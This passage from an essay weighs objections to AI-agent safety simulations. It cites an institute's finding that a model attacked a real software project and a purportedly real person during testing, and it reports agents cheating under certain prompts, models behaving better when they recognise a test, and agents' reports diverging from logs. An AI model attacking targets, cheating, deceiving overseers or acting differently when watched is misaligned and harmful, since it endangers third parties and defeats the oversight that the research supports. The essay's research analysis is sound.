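Another objection is that the models may be role-playing. A model in a town with a police station and commands for theft and arson may act out a crime story because the setting resembles one. The incidents with real tools weaken this objection but don't remove it, since a model may mistake a real system for a test. The UK AI Security Institute examined this possibility in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the institute's test. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated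 person, the model attacked just as often. The model may not have believed this, but the result makes it risky to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation as acting. Good behaviour in a simulation can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work.

The best-supported objection is that results depend on the wording of the prompt. One sentence raised cheating among Vaid's agents from 6% to 44%, and Shi's settlement prompt asked agents what they would keep private. Real systems have prompts too, so simulations are worth running to find dangerous sentences. But the percentages were measured under particular instructions and can't serve as estimates for other systems.

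A company can get a more useful figure by running its own agents in a simulation with the prompts and permissions they will have at work. It could measure how often the agents' reports don't match the logs, both in the simulation and after deployment. The experiments in the table don't include this comparison, so they can't show how well the rate of deception in a game predicts the rate in use.
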